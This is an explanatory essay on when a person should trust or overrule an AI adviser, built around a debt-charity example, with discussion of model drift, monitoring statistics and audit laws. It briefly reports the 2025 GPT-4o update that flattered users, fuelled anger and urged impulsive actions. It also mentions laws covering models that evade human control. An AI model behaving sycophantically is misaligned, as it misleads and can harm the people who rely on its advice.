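The more accurate the AI is, the better the person has to be at spotting its errors before she should overrule it. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90 per cent she has to be more than 9 times as likely, and at 97 per cent more than 32 times.

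Overruling can be worthwhile at a lower standard for two reasons. The first is that one mistake may do more harm than the other. If the AI tells her to ignore a court letter, and wrongly ignoring it would be 20 times as bad as answering it needlessly, she should answer it unless the AI is more than about 95 per cent likely to be right.

Overruling the AI can also help when the person has a better alternative than choosing the opposite answer. Suppose that Ana, in the case where she overrules often, takes her 15 doubtful answers to a human adviser, who gets 12 of them right. The AI got 10 right, so she gains two correct answers and her accuracy rises to 92 per cent. When she acted on the same doubts alone, she lost five correct answers.

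### Can people pick out the errors?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations often fell short on tasks that involved making decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks.

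Combinations of people and AI did better where people outperformed the AI. Where people were worse than the AI, giving them the final decision made the results worse. Clark's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. This is roughly what the track-record argument predicts. It also counts against Ana overruling the AI, since under Raz's condition people should defer exactly where the AI is better than they are.

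The AI systems in these experiments are old. A person and an AI together may also do worse than the AI alone but still better than the person alone, which is the comparison Raz makes. The averages don't show how many overrides were useful, though some of the studies discussed earlier allow a rough estimate.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, people rejected about 37 per cent of a single adviser's wrong answers and 16 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, with an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would reject about 14 right answers for every 4 wrong ones.

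The trial at Penda's clinics in Kenya suggests that trained people can also overrule an AI too often. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 920 of them sound, yet clinicians completely disregarded 230 of the 1,000. Even if those 230 included all of the other 80, at least 150 of them, or 65 per cent, were sound. Some of these overrides may have done no harm, because the clinician may have had an equally good plan.

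Noticing that an AI's answer is doubtful isn't always enough to justify overruling it. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, when people rejected a model's answers, those answers were mostly wrong. But the questions had more than two options, and the answers people chose instead were right even less often than the model's.

People seem to have some sense of when an AI is wrong, but that sense alone usually doesn't justify overruling a good AI. Ana needs more specific grounds to do so.

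### Lange's four grounds

Lange proposes such grounds as part of a total evidence view of deference to AI. Lange worries that people will assume a successful system has already considered everything they know, and will therefore drop their own reasons even more readily than they would for a human expert. On Lange's account, a person should defer by default to an AI of demonstrated reliability, but withhold or revisit that deference if

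- the question lies outside the AI's validated domain
- evidence suggests that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- she has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Lange describes the AI's output as one contributory reason among others. But under the rule, Ana should defer unless an exception applies, which is closer to pre-emption with exceptions than to weighing. That is probably an advantage, because a list of exceptions is much easier to test than someone's private weighing of reasons. The list also gives her something to watch for, and Lange thinks staying alert in this way would help professionals keep their skills.

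Lange accepts that few current systems deserve even this default. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close to meeting these conditions.

The exceptions are reasons not to rely on the AI, but they don't justify believing the opposite of what it recommends. For example, clients with changing incomes are outside the AI's validated domain, but they would have been right only 45 per cent of the time if they had always taken the option it didn't recommend.

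### Clear mistakes and great ones

Raz saw a problem with adding terrible mistakes to Lange's list of cases in which Ana should overrule the AI, because a great mistake is not always a clear one. A deadline of 31 April would be a clear mistake, though perhaps a small one. If the AI misreads the rule on jointly owned cars, she could lose the car and her job, but she may have no way to see the mistake. To find a great mistake, she would often have to work through the whole question herself, which would defeat the purpose of asking the AI. She can recognise a clear mistake without, in Raz's words, "going through the underlying reasoning".

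According to *Lack of Authority*, Raz was reluctant to accept that an authority's directives stop binding people when the directives are clearly wrong. But Ana has no duty to obey the AI, so she can ignore the deadline.

Quigley points out that many mistakes are neither obvious nor hidden, and calls these cases "suspicious". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were useful only for medical workers and people who were or might be infected. It also wanted masks saved for medical workers, who would wear them whether or not they were infected. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, argued in the *New York Times* in March 2020 that this made no sense, and the agency changed its advice in April. She could see the inconsistency without knowing more about viruses than the agency did.

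Quigley adds that the agency's failure on masks was not a good reason to distrust its later advice on vaccines. Similarly, if the AI gives Ana an impossible deadline, she should check its other dates, but she has much less reason to doubt its judgment about her car.

### Which grounds can the charity test beforehand?

A ground for overruling is testable in advance if someone can apply it before knowing the right answer. The charity can then go through old cases, mark those where the ground applies, and count how often the AI was right. All the figures in the table below are invented, including those for changing incomes and for the adviser, which come from the charity's earlier trials.

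| Reason for doubt | Cases | AI right | Other answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is about a jointly owned car, where the AI has erred before | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| The client knows a relevant fact that the form didn't ask for | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| The client's income changes weekly | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| A human adviser disagrees | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| The client feels that the answer is wrong | 80 | 62 | 18 |

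Recurring errors are the easiest to test. But if the charity noticed the problem with jointly owned cars in these same 30 cases, it has to confirm the problem in new cases, because some pattern will turn up by chance in any list of mistakes.

Disagreement can also be tested as a reason to switch, and here it is a poor one. The adviser was right in only a third of the disagreements, so she doesn't meet Lange's requirement of being comparably reliable on these questions. Her objection may still be a good reason to ask a third person.

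The validated domain can be tested less fully. A form can show that a client falls outside it, but a charity with no cases like hers can't tell her how much worse the AI will perform. A client's feeling that something is wrong, or the AI's own low confidence, can be scored like any other signal. In this example, the feeling is wrong more than three times out of four.

Missing facts are the hardest, because the important one may be something nobody thought to list. The 20 cases in the table probably involve 20 different facts, and 12 out of 20 could easily be chance. Ana can usually do better than overruling the AI by giving it the fact and asking again, an option Lange also mentions. She should do this in a new conversation, without saying which answer she hopes for, so that a change is more likely to reflect the fact than her preference. If the answer stays the same, she can no longer reject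 it on the ground that the AI lacked the fact.

Ana could doubt the AI's answer about her car on any of these grounds. If she only has a feeling that the AI is wrong, she should probably believe the AI. If she doubts the answer because she owns the car jointly, and the charity has confirmed that the AI usually gets joint ownership wrong, she shouldn't rely on the answer and should ask an adviser before she risks the car.

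## How long does a finding of reliability last, and when must it be checked again?

The charity's finding that the AI usually gets joint ownership wrong applies to the version it tested, under the insolvency rules then in force. If the developer has since corrected the fault, Ana would be rejecting good advice about her car. The update that corrected it could also have introduced a fault elsewhere, where she has no reason to look.

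Drift is a change in the system, its users or the world that makes past performance a poorer guide to future performance. Raz's condition compares the AI with Ana, so it may also no longer be met when only she has changed.

### What can change

A model may change without getting a new name. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked "GPT-4o" the same question on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday could have used three different systems.

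OpenAI's automatic tests of the update had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. So the charity wouldn't have known when to retest, and a retest on eligibility questions might well have missed the change.

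The Decoder reported that OpenAI changed how GPT-5.5 Instant wrote its answers without renaming the model. Even a change of style can matter, since in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident.

The software around a model can change its answers while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. This fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third could make the software discard the most probable next word, and the same prompt might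 work on one request and fail on the next.

Faults like these are hard to find by testing. Suppose a misrouted request has a 60 per cent chance of a right answer instead of 90. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.24 percentage points. Even at 16 per cent, it falls by 4.8 points. But if a user's first message went to the wrong server, her later messages were likely to go there too, so her answers could be much worse than the average suggests. The rate also varied by route, peaking at 0.18 per cent of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

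The software around a model can have a large effect on its test results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the game. The standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The other uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day.

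Settings also affected the score. With the standard harness, the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning off and 17.5 per cent with reasoning set to "low". A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage made this mistake.

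A similar change could affect Ana even if the model stays the same. If the app on her phone starts summarizing long conversations, the summary might leave out her sister's loan, which she mentioned at the beginning. The charity wouldn't notice this if it had tested the AI only on short forms.

The world can also change while a system stays the same. The University of Michigan's hospital used a program from the company Epic to predict which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the program off in April 2020 because it was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the COVID-19 pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a fever was no longer the same evidence of sepsis.

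For the charity, a new rule on jointly owned cars would have this effect. A change in the mix of clients is less serious. If a large local employer moved its staff to shift work, and the share of clients with changing incomes rose from a sixth to half, overall accuracy would fall from 90 to 76 per cent. But the separate figures for steady and changing incomes would still be correct, which is a good reason to publish those instead of the average.

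People may also start using a system for something new. OpenAI noted in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year before. The charity's clients might ask only about court forms at first, then, after a few good answers, ask whether to tell their partners about the debt. The tests on court forms wouldn't show whether the system's advice on that is reliable.

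Finally, Ana may change. Suppose that when she enters a repayment plan, she would correctly answer 70 per cent of questions about dealing with creditors. After three years of experience, she might answer 92 per cent correctly, and an AI that is still right 90 per cent of the time would no longer be a better judge than she is. Her aims may change too. If her sister forgives the loan, any recommendation that depended on repaying it is out of date, however reliable the AI was.

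### Models that leave before their results arrive

A model is often retired before anyone can learn how a client's choice turned out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and it was due to leave ChatGPT on 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. By then, nobody could have known how even a client it advised on its first day would be doing after a year, let alone whether she would complete a six-year plan. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT only four months after its release. GPT-5.5 came out only seven weeks after GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5*.

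If Ana uses ChatGPT directly, she may not notice when the model changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that the "Latest" option for paying users moves to newer models, and that people who reach a usage limit may continue with a different model. Old conversations also continue on newer models, and OpenAI warns that "outputs may differ". So even if Ana returns to the conversation where she got good advice last winter, she may be asking a different model.

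The charity can get more stability by connecting its own software to a particular version of a model. GPT-5.5 was to remain available this way after leaving ChatGPT. According to the community-run site endoflife.date, this kind of access lasted over three and a half years for GPT-4 and was due to last 16 months for GPT-5, but it lasted just over five months for GPT-5.3 Chat. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. Preview models may disappear after about two weeks.

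The charity could also run a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, so that nobody could withdraw it. The model would then stay the same for as long as the charity liked, but the insolvency rules would still change.

Some of the charity's evidence remains useful after the model is replaced. Its files show how past clients fared in repayment plans and in insolvency, and those results depended on which option the clients took, not on which AI was available. The charity can therefore reuse the files to estimate how a new version's recommendations would have worked out. This takes days instead of years, though it has the weaknesses of any estimate from old files.

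The charity can no longer rely on its evidence about how clients used the old system. It doesn't know whether the new version asks about family loans as often, or whether clients follow its advice as readily, so it has to collect new evidence.

### How much of an old record still counts

The charity can count each old case as a fraction of a new one, rather than treating the old record as fully valid or ignoring it.

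Suppose the previous version answered 450 of 500 questions correctly, and the new one has answered 30 of 40 correctly so far. If an old case is worth a tenth of a new one, the 500 count as 50, with 45 right. The estimate for the new version is then

$$\frac{45+30}{50+40} \approx 83\%$$

At full weight, the old record would have raised the estimate to 89 per cent. Without it, the estimate would be 75 per cent.

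The right discount depends on how much accuracy usually shifts between versions. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of that shift, $n_0$ the number of old cases and $p$ the old accuracy. The old record is then worth about this many new cases:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{p(1-p)}{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n_0}+s^2}$$

The first term below the line is the uncertainty due to chance in the old sample, and $s^2$ is the uncertainty about what has changed since. For 500 old cases at 90 per cent accuracy, the results are:

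| Usual shift between versions | What 500 old cases are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 320 cases |
| 4 points | about 50 |
| 10 points | about 9 |

Counting 500 old cases as 50 is therefore reasonable if accuracy usually moves by about 4 points between versions. With the same 4-point shift, even 5,000 old cases would count as only about 56, because no amount of evidence about the old version shows how far the new one has moved.

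The charity can estimate $s$ by running several past versions on the same files while they are still available, though three or four versions would give only a rough figure. It should also watch for results that the discount can't explain. If the new version were still right 90 per cent of the time, it would get 10 or more questions wrong in only about one of every 200 tests of 40 questions. After such a result, the charity should suspect an unusually large change and give the old record even less weight.

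Applying the same discount to all old answers would often be wrong. If the legislature rewrites the rule on cars, a model's old answers about cars are no longer evidence of its reliability on that subject, since an answer that was right then may be wrong now. Its old answers about adding up a household budget keep most of their value as evidence if the model is the same.

Discounting earlier cases after an update matters most for rare errors. If 3,000 cases without a grave mistake now count as only 300, the charity can rule out a grave-mistake rate above 1 in 100, but no longer one above 1 in 1,000.

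### Watching for a fall in accuracy

Once clients are using the AI, the charity can keep scoring its answers. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, it needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2\approx 70$$

scored cases. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 again sets the power at 80 per cent. To detect a fall to 85 per cent, the charity would need about 250 cases. With 400 clients a year and one scored answer from each, 70 cases take about nine weeks, plus the weeks an official needs to decide the last of them.

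This calculation assumes that the charity waits for all 70 before looking at the result. If it repeated the test after every case and stopped at the first bad result, the chance of a false alarm would be much higher than 5 per cent.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. It compares how probable the answers so far would be if accuracy were 80 per cent with how probable they would be if it were still 90. After $n$ answers, of which $w$ were wrong, the ratio is

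$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.20}{0.10}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.90}\right)^{n-w}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Each wrong answer doubles it and each right answer lowers it by a ninth. The charity raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If the AI gets 4 of the first 40 answers wrong, as expected at 90 per cent accuracy, the ratio is about 0.23. If it gets 10 wrong, the ratio is about 30, so the charity will have raised the alarm by then. If accuracy really is 90 per cent, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the charity checks it.

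The ratio is calculated as if accuracy had already fallen before the first answer counted. That suits a new version of the model, because the charity can start the count on the day it arrives, but not a fall that could begin at any time. After 100 answers at 90 per cent accuracy, the ratio would typically be about 0.026. If accuracy then fell to 80 per cent, the ratio would have to rise from that low value, and the alarm would take over 150 more cases on average, compared with a little over 70 if the count had started when accuracy fell.

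The usual remedy is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that good results in January can't hide bad ones in June. The alarm then goes off about 55 cases after a fall to 80 per cent, or sooner if the ratio was already above 1 when the fall began. But the 1-in-20 guarantee no longer holds, since a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm. With these figures, a false alarm would occur about once every 600 cases, or every year and a half at the charity.

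The charity also has to choose how large a fall in accuracy to look for. If accuracy drops to 85 per cent, a ratio that compares 90 per cent accuracy with 80 per cent hardly rises on average, and the charity could wait a very long time for an alarm. All these figures assume that errors are independent, that the marking is correct, and that the charity scores every case or a random selection. If it scored only the cases clients complained about, accuracy would seem much lower than it is.

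An alarm makes it more likely that accuracy has fallen, but doesn't prove it. If the charity thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a new version was this much worse, a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise that to about 51 per cent. That is a good reason to pause the AI and investigate, but not to announce that it has failed.

Scoring new cases is slow because the charity has to wait for outcomes. It can find some changes much faster by sending the AI the same 200 old cases every week. If about 6 answers usually differ from one week to the next, and this week 30 do, then something in the system has probably changed. The charity learns this the same day and can then check whether the new answers are better or worse. But the questions are old, so they can't reveal a change in the clients or the law. The two kinds of check therefore find different things:

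| Change | The same old cases, repeated | New cases, scored as results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Yes, within days | Yes, but slowly |
| A fault that affects 1 request in 100 | Probably not | Probably not |
| New insolvency rules | No | Yes |
| Clients leave out more information | No | Yes, if the charity scores the advice they actually received |
| Clients become better at deciding alone | No | Only if they first write down their own answers |

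The old cases should go through the same app and servers as clients' questions. After its three faults, Anthropic said it would test quality continuously on the systems that serve its users, because its existing tests had missed the problems people were reporting. The tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could make an answer worse without making the model fail.

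### How often to check

Monitoring won't find every problem, so the charity also needs full checks from time to time, in which advisers go through the AI's conversations with clients as well as its scores. These checks use money that could pay for advice, but the longer the charity waits between them, the longer clients will get bad advice if monitoring has missed a problem.

A simple calculation balances these costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $h$ the chance that the AI's reliability lapses in a given month, and $L$ the loss for each month that a lapse goes unnoticed. If the charity checks every $T$ months, it spends $c/T$ a month on checks. A lapse is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts $T/2$ months before the charity finds it. The expected monthly cost is therefore about

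$$K(T)=\frac{c}{T}+\frac{hLT}{2}$$

This is lowest where a slightly longer interval would save as much on checks as it would add in losses, so that

$$\frac{c}{T^2}=\frac{hL}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}$$

Suppose a check costs 2,000 and the monthly chance of a lapse is 5 per cent, which would be about right if the developer changed the model every two months and one change in ten made the advice much worse. Suppose also that a lapse costs clients 20,000 a month, because a tenth of the charity's 33 monthly clients get bad advice that they wouldn't have got before, and each loses about 6,000. Then $T$ is $\sqrt{4{,}000/1{,}000}$, or two months.

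The charity doesn't need exact figures. Checking every two months costs 2,000 a month in total, including expected losses to clients, and checking every month or every four months costs 2,500. Because of the square root, the best interval only doubles if checks become four times as expensive. But checking once a year would cost roughly 6,000 a month, nearly all from harm to clients.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

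- The chance of a lapse is the same every month, and small enough that two lapses rarely happen between checks.
- A check always finds a lapse and never reports one that isn't there.
- Nobody discovers the lapse in the meantime.
- The loss is the same each month and stops as soon as the charity finds the lapse.

If each check has only an 80 per cent chance of finding a lapse, the average lapse lasts three quarters of an interval instead of half, because a missed lapse continues until a later check finds it. The best interval then falls from two months to about seven weeks. If clients complain quickly when advice goes wrong, the charity can check less often. But clients who lose money because they chose the wrong option may never find out, and so never complain.

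The loss is harder to treat as constant. One client who loses her home may account for most of a year's harm, which the average doesn't show. Some losses also continue after the charity finds the fault, since it can't reverse an insolvency that has already gone through. The charity might therefore prefer to check more often than the formula implies.

The charity also has to be able to complete a check within the interval. It sees only about 67 clients in two months, and many of their outcomes won't be known by then, so most of its checks will have to use old files, expert review of recent conversations, or cases pooled with other charities.

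### Events that call for a check at once

The formula also assumes that a lapse is equally likely to begin on any day. But many lapses begin with an event the charity can see, such as a new version of the model, a change in the app or a new insolvency law. After such an event, it makes little sense to wait seven weeks for the next scheduled check.

Suppose four fifths of lapses begin with events like these, and the charity checks after each one. The monthly chance of a lapse from any other cause is then 1 per cent, and the best interval between scheduled checks grows from two months to about four and a half. The charity still needs scheduled checks to catch lapses like those caused by the unannounced GPT-4o update and by the faults that Anthropic didn't recognise at first.

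Some events leave time to prepare. With six months' notice that a model will retire, the charity could put about 200 clients' questions to both the old version and its replacement and compare the answers. With two weeks' notice, it could do this for only about 15 clients, which is a good reason not to build a service for people in debt on a preview model that might be retired that quickly. The charity should also keep its records of models it has stopped using, since a model can return. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after some paying users asked for more time, and then scheduled its retirement for February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

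When the law changes, the charity should act without waiting for a test. If a new rule on cars takes effect on Monday, the charity already knows that the old answers may be wrong. It should stop the AI from answering questions about cars until someone has given the AI the new rule and checked the results.

Complaints are the hardest events to judge. In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update were just as vague. The charity can avoid arguing about each complaint by deciding beforehand what will trigger a check, such as a single grave error or three similar complaints in a week. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before anyone has an interest in explaining a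 complaint away.

Some events affect only one client. If Ana moves from shift work to a steady salary, the charity's warning no longer applies to her. If she stays on the repayment plan but loses her job in the third year, she needs new advice, even if the recommendation was right when she received it.

The charity should also recheck its reasons for keeping clients away from the AI. It excluded people with changing incomes because of one version's errors. If the next version gets 88 of the same 100 old cases right, up from 55, and does about as well on new ones, those clients would be waiting six weeks for a human adviser because of a fault that no longer exists.

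## What can one person check, and what needs an institution?

Ana could not have found out by herself that a new version had corrected that fault. She would have needed 100 old cases from clients with changing incomes, and the right answer to each. But she can gather some evidence in an evening, and some of it more easily than the charity can.

The table sorts this evidence by the five claims that make up Raz's inequality.

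| Claim | What Ana can do | What takes an institution |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does better than she does | Write down her own answers to a few questions she can settle next week, then compare | Score the AI and unaided clients on the same cases |
| It does so on questions like hers | Ask whether anyone has tested cases like hers | Score each kind of client separately |
| It does so by her reasons | Find out who pays for it, and look for concerns it has left out | Change clients' stated aims in many cases and see whether the advice changes to match |
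| It does so as she uses it | Reread her messages for missing facts | Give access by lottery and follow up real users |
| It still does so now | Ask which version the charity tested, and when | Monitor the answers and repeat the tests |

### What an evening of checking is worth

Ana can ask the AI questions close to her problem that she already knows the answer to. If a court once took money from her wages, for example, she knows how much it let her keep. She can also ask about her choice in two separate conversations, saying in one that she hopes for the plan and in the other that she hopes for insolvency. She can open the sources the AI cites and look up who pays the developer.

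How much each check should change Ana's view of the AI depends on how often an AI that is a worse judge than she is would also pass it. In this table, which uses invented figures, she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is a better judge than she is.

| Check | Better judges that pass | Worse judges that pass | Her estimate after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
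| It gets ten questions she knows all right | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| It recommends the same option whatever she hopes for | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Three cited sources all support its claims | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Nobody with a stake in her choice pays the developer | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

In the last three rows, a failure changes her estimate much more than a pass does, because most systems pass whether or not they are good judges. If the AI passes all four checks, and the checks are independent, her estimate rises to 75 per cent. If it passes the first three and she then finds that creditors pay the developer, her estimate falls to 39 per cent.

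Even 75 per cent is probably too high, because the checks overlap. A careful developer will produce a system that cites real pages and gives steady answers. The AI the charity tested might pass all four checks and still be right in only 55 per cent of cases like Ana's. The checks she ran that evening are therefore more useful for rejecting a bad adviser than for confirming a good one.

The charity's eligibility trial gives much stronger evidence. The AI and the adviser disagreed on 60 questions, and the AI was right on 40 of them. Compare the hypothesis that it wins two thirds of such disagreements with the hypothesis that the two are equally good:

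$$\frac{(2/3)^{40}\,(1/3)^{20}}{(1/2)^{60}} \approx 30$$

From even odds, this result would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 97 per cent. The figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because "two thirds" is the rate that best fits the result. The result is also about eligibility, where the AI was compared with an adviser, and not about Ana's choice.

Individual checks are more useful when someone collects them. If each of the charity's 400 yearly clients opened three cited sources and reported what she found, the charity would have 1,200 results a year, enough to see which subjects the AI gets wrong.

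### A staged procedure for the charity

*Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* calls a society "epistemically secure" if people can reliably identify true information or trustworthy sources. For AI advice, this depends largely on institutions that test a system before people rely on it. The charity can test a system in stages, ordered so that a bad AI fails before it can do much harm.

The charity should begin by writing down which questions the AI may answer, for whom, and how to recognise a right answer. "Can it give debt advice?" is too vague to test. The charity can mark answers about eligibility against officials' decisions. To mark advice about insolvency, it has to choose between a panel's judgment and clients' later results, and it should do so before seeing any of the AI's answers.

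Next, the charity should measure its own advisers, before they start reading the AI's answers. It can get a rough estimate even without knowing the right answers. Suppose two advisers separately answer 200 yes-or-no questions and agree on 110, or 55 per cent. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their accuracy $a$ satisfies

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.55$$

so each is right about 66 per cent of the time, assuming that they do better than chance. Ten more agreements would have given 72 per cent, and ten fewer would have suggested that they were guessing. If they learned the same mistaken rule, they are less accurate than the formula implies. The charity should also record what clients would choose unaided.

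The AI can then run alongside the advisers, with nobody acting on its answers. It receives what each client typed before her appointment, not the adviser's fuller notes. At 400 clients a year, the charity would need about seven months to collect the 230 or so eligibility questions that a fair comparison requires. Ignoring the AI's answers raises one ethical problem, because it may notice an urgent danger that the adviser missed. Someone who takes no part in the scoring should therefore read its warnings about evictions and court deadlines the same day.

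If the AI does well, the charity can offer it by lottery to the kinds of client for whom it did well. With 200 clients in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more in the share of clients free of problem debt. Eight charities of the same size could enrol 3,200 clients in a year, enough to detect a 5-point gap if everyone offered the AI uses it.

After a good result, the charity should give the AI a limited remit, starting with advice whose effects clients can reverse. Someone who brings the wrong papers can come back with the right ones, but Ana can't undo an insolvency. Each new kind of question should go through the earlier stages before the AI handles it.

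Before the launch, the charity should also publish the results that would end this remit, such as these:

- The AI tells a client to ignore a court letter.
- The running likelihood ratio for a fall in accuracy reaches 20, and a review confirms the fall.
- Clients who were offered the AI do clearly worse than those who weren't.
- A scheduled recheck finds that clients now do as well without it.

The trustees, not the manager who chose the AI, should decide whether one of these has happened. The charity also has to keep enough human advisers to take over. If it has dismissed both advisers, it may keep using an AI it no longer trusts because it has nothing else to offer.

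### Who vouches for the charity?

Ana can't repeat the charity's trial, so she has to decide whether to believe its report. Goldman's meta-experts could help her. A regulator could inspect the charity, an auditor could go through its files, or an independent evaluator could test the AI again. But then she needs a reason to trust the meta-expert, and Levy points out that citing further experts only raises the same question about them.

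This regress could in theory go on forever, but the first check or two can be very informative if the checkers are independent. Suppose Ana thinks it 50 per cent likely that the charity tested the AI properly. A pass from an auditor who passes 95 per cent of proper tests and 20 per cent of bad ones would raise that to 83 per cent. If the auditor loses business by failing anyone, and so passes 90 per cent of bad tests, a pass would raise it to only 51 per cent, though the certificate might look identical.

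Publishing methods reduces reliance on any one auditor. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, and they had no reason to protect it. Ana can benefit from publication without understanding the method, as long as people who do understand it are free to criticise it and have some reason to.

Penalties make a false certificate expensive. If an auditor would keep a contract worth 50,000 by approving a bad test, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out, the penalty has to exceed 500,000 to remove the financial incentive. Losing the right to work as an auditor might be a large enough penalty.

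None of this gives Ana certainty, but it gives her questions she can answer, such as who pays the auditor and whether it has ever failed a system. If it has passed all 40 systems it examined, they may all have been good, but she has no evidence that it would fail a bad one.

### When developers grade their own systems

A developer usually knows more about its system than an outside auditor does, and often finds faults first. But the developer also chooses the test, the settings and which results to publish, so it can show a mediocre system at its best. It may also fail to test for the right thing, as OpenAI did before releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

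Unfavourable results deserve more weight than favourable ones. If a developer reports that its adviser handles changing incomes badly, it will probably lose sales, so it has little reason to say so unless it is true. For favourable results, Ana and the charity should look for signs that the developer limited its own choices, for example by letting an outsider rerun the test on new cases.

The charity has a similar conflict of interest, because it chose the AI, paid for it and wants a shorter waiting list. It could exchange files with a charity in another town, with clients' names removed, so that each marks the other's cases.

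### What present rules certify

Some governments now require or encourage outside checks on AI, mostly for safety. None of the rules below certifies that advice is good for the person who receives it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

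The law addresses independence, published methods and penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the final text, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must describe its methods, and the developer must publish the report with any necessary redactions. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company this large, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

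But the audit concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. If an AI gave 10,000 people bad advice about insolvency and each lost $6,000, the audit wouldn't cover the $60 million loss. Part of the auditor's job is also to check whether the developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself.

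California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Their pay cannot depend on their findings, and the agency must have a procedure for suspending them. Nobody has to hire one. The agency must also state that publishing its criteria doesn't endorse any AI system.

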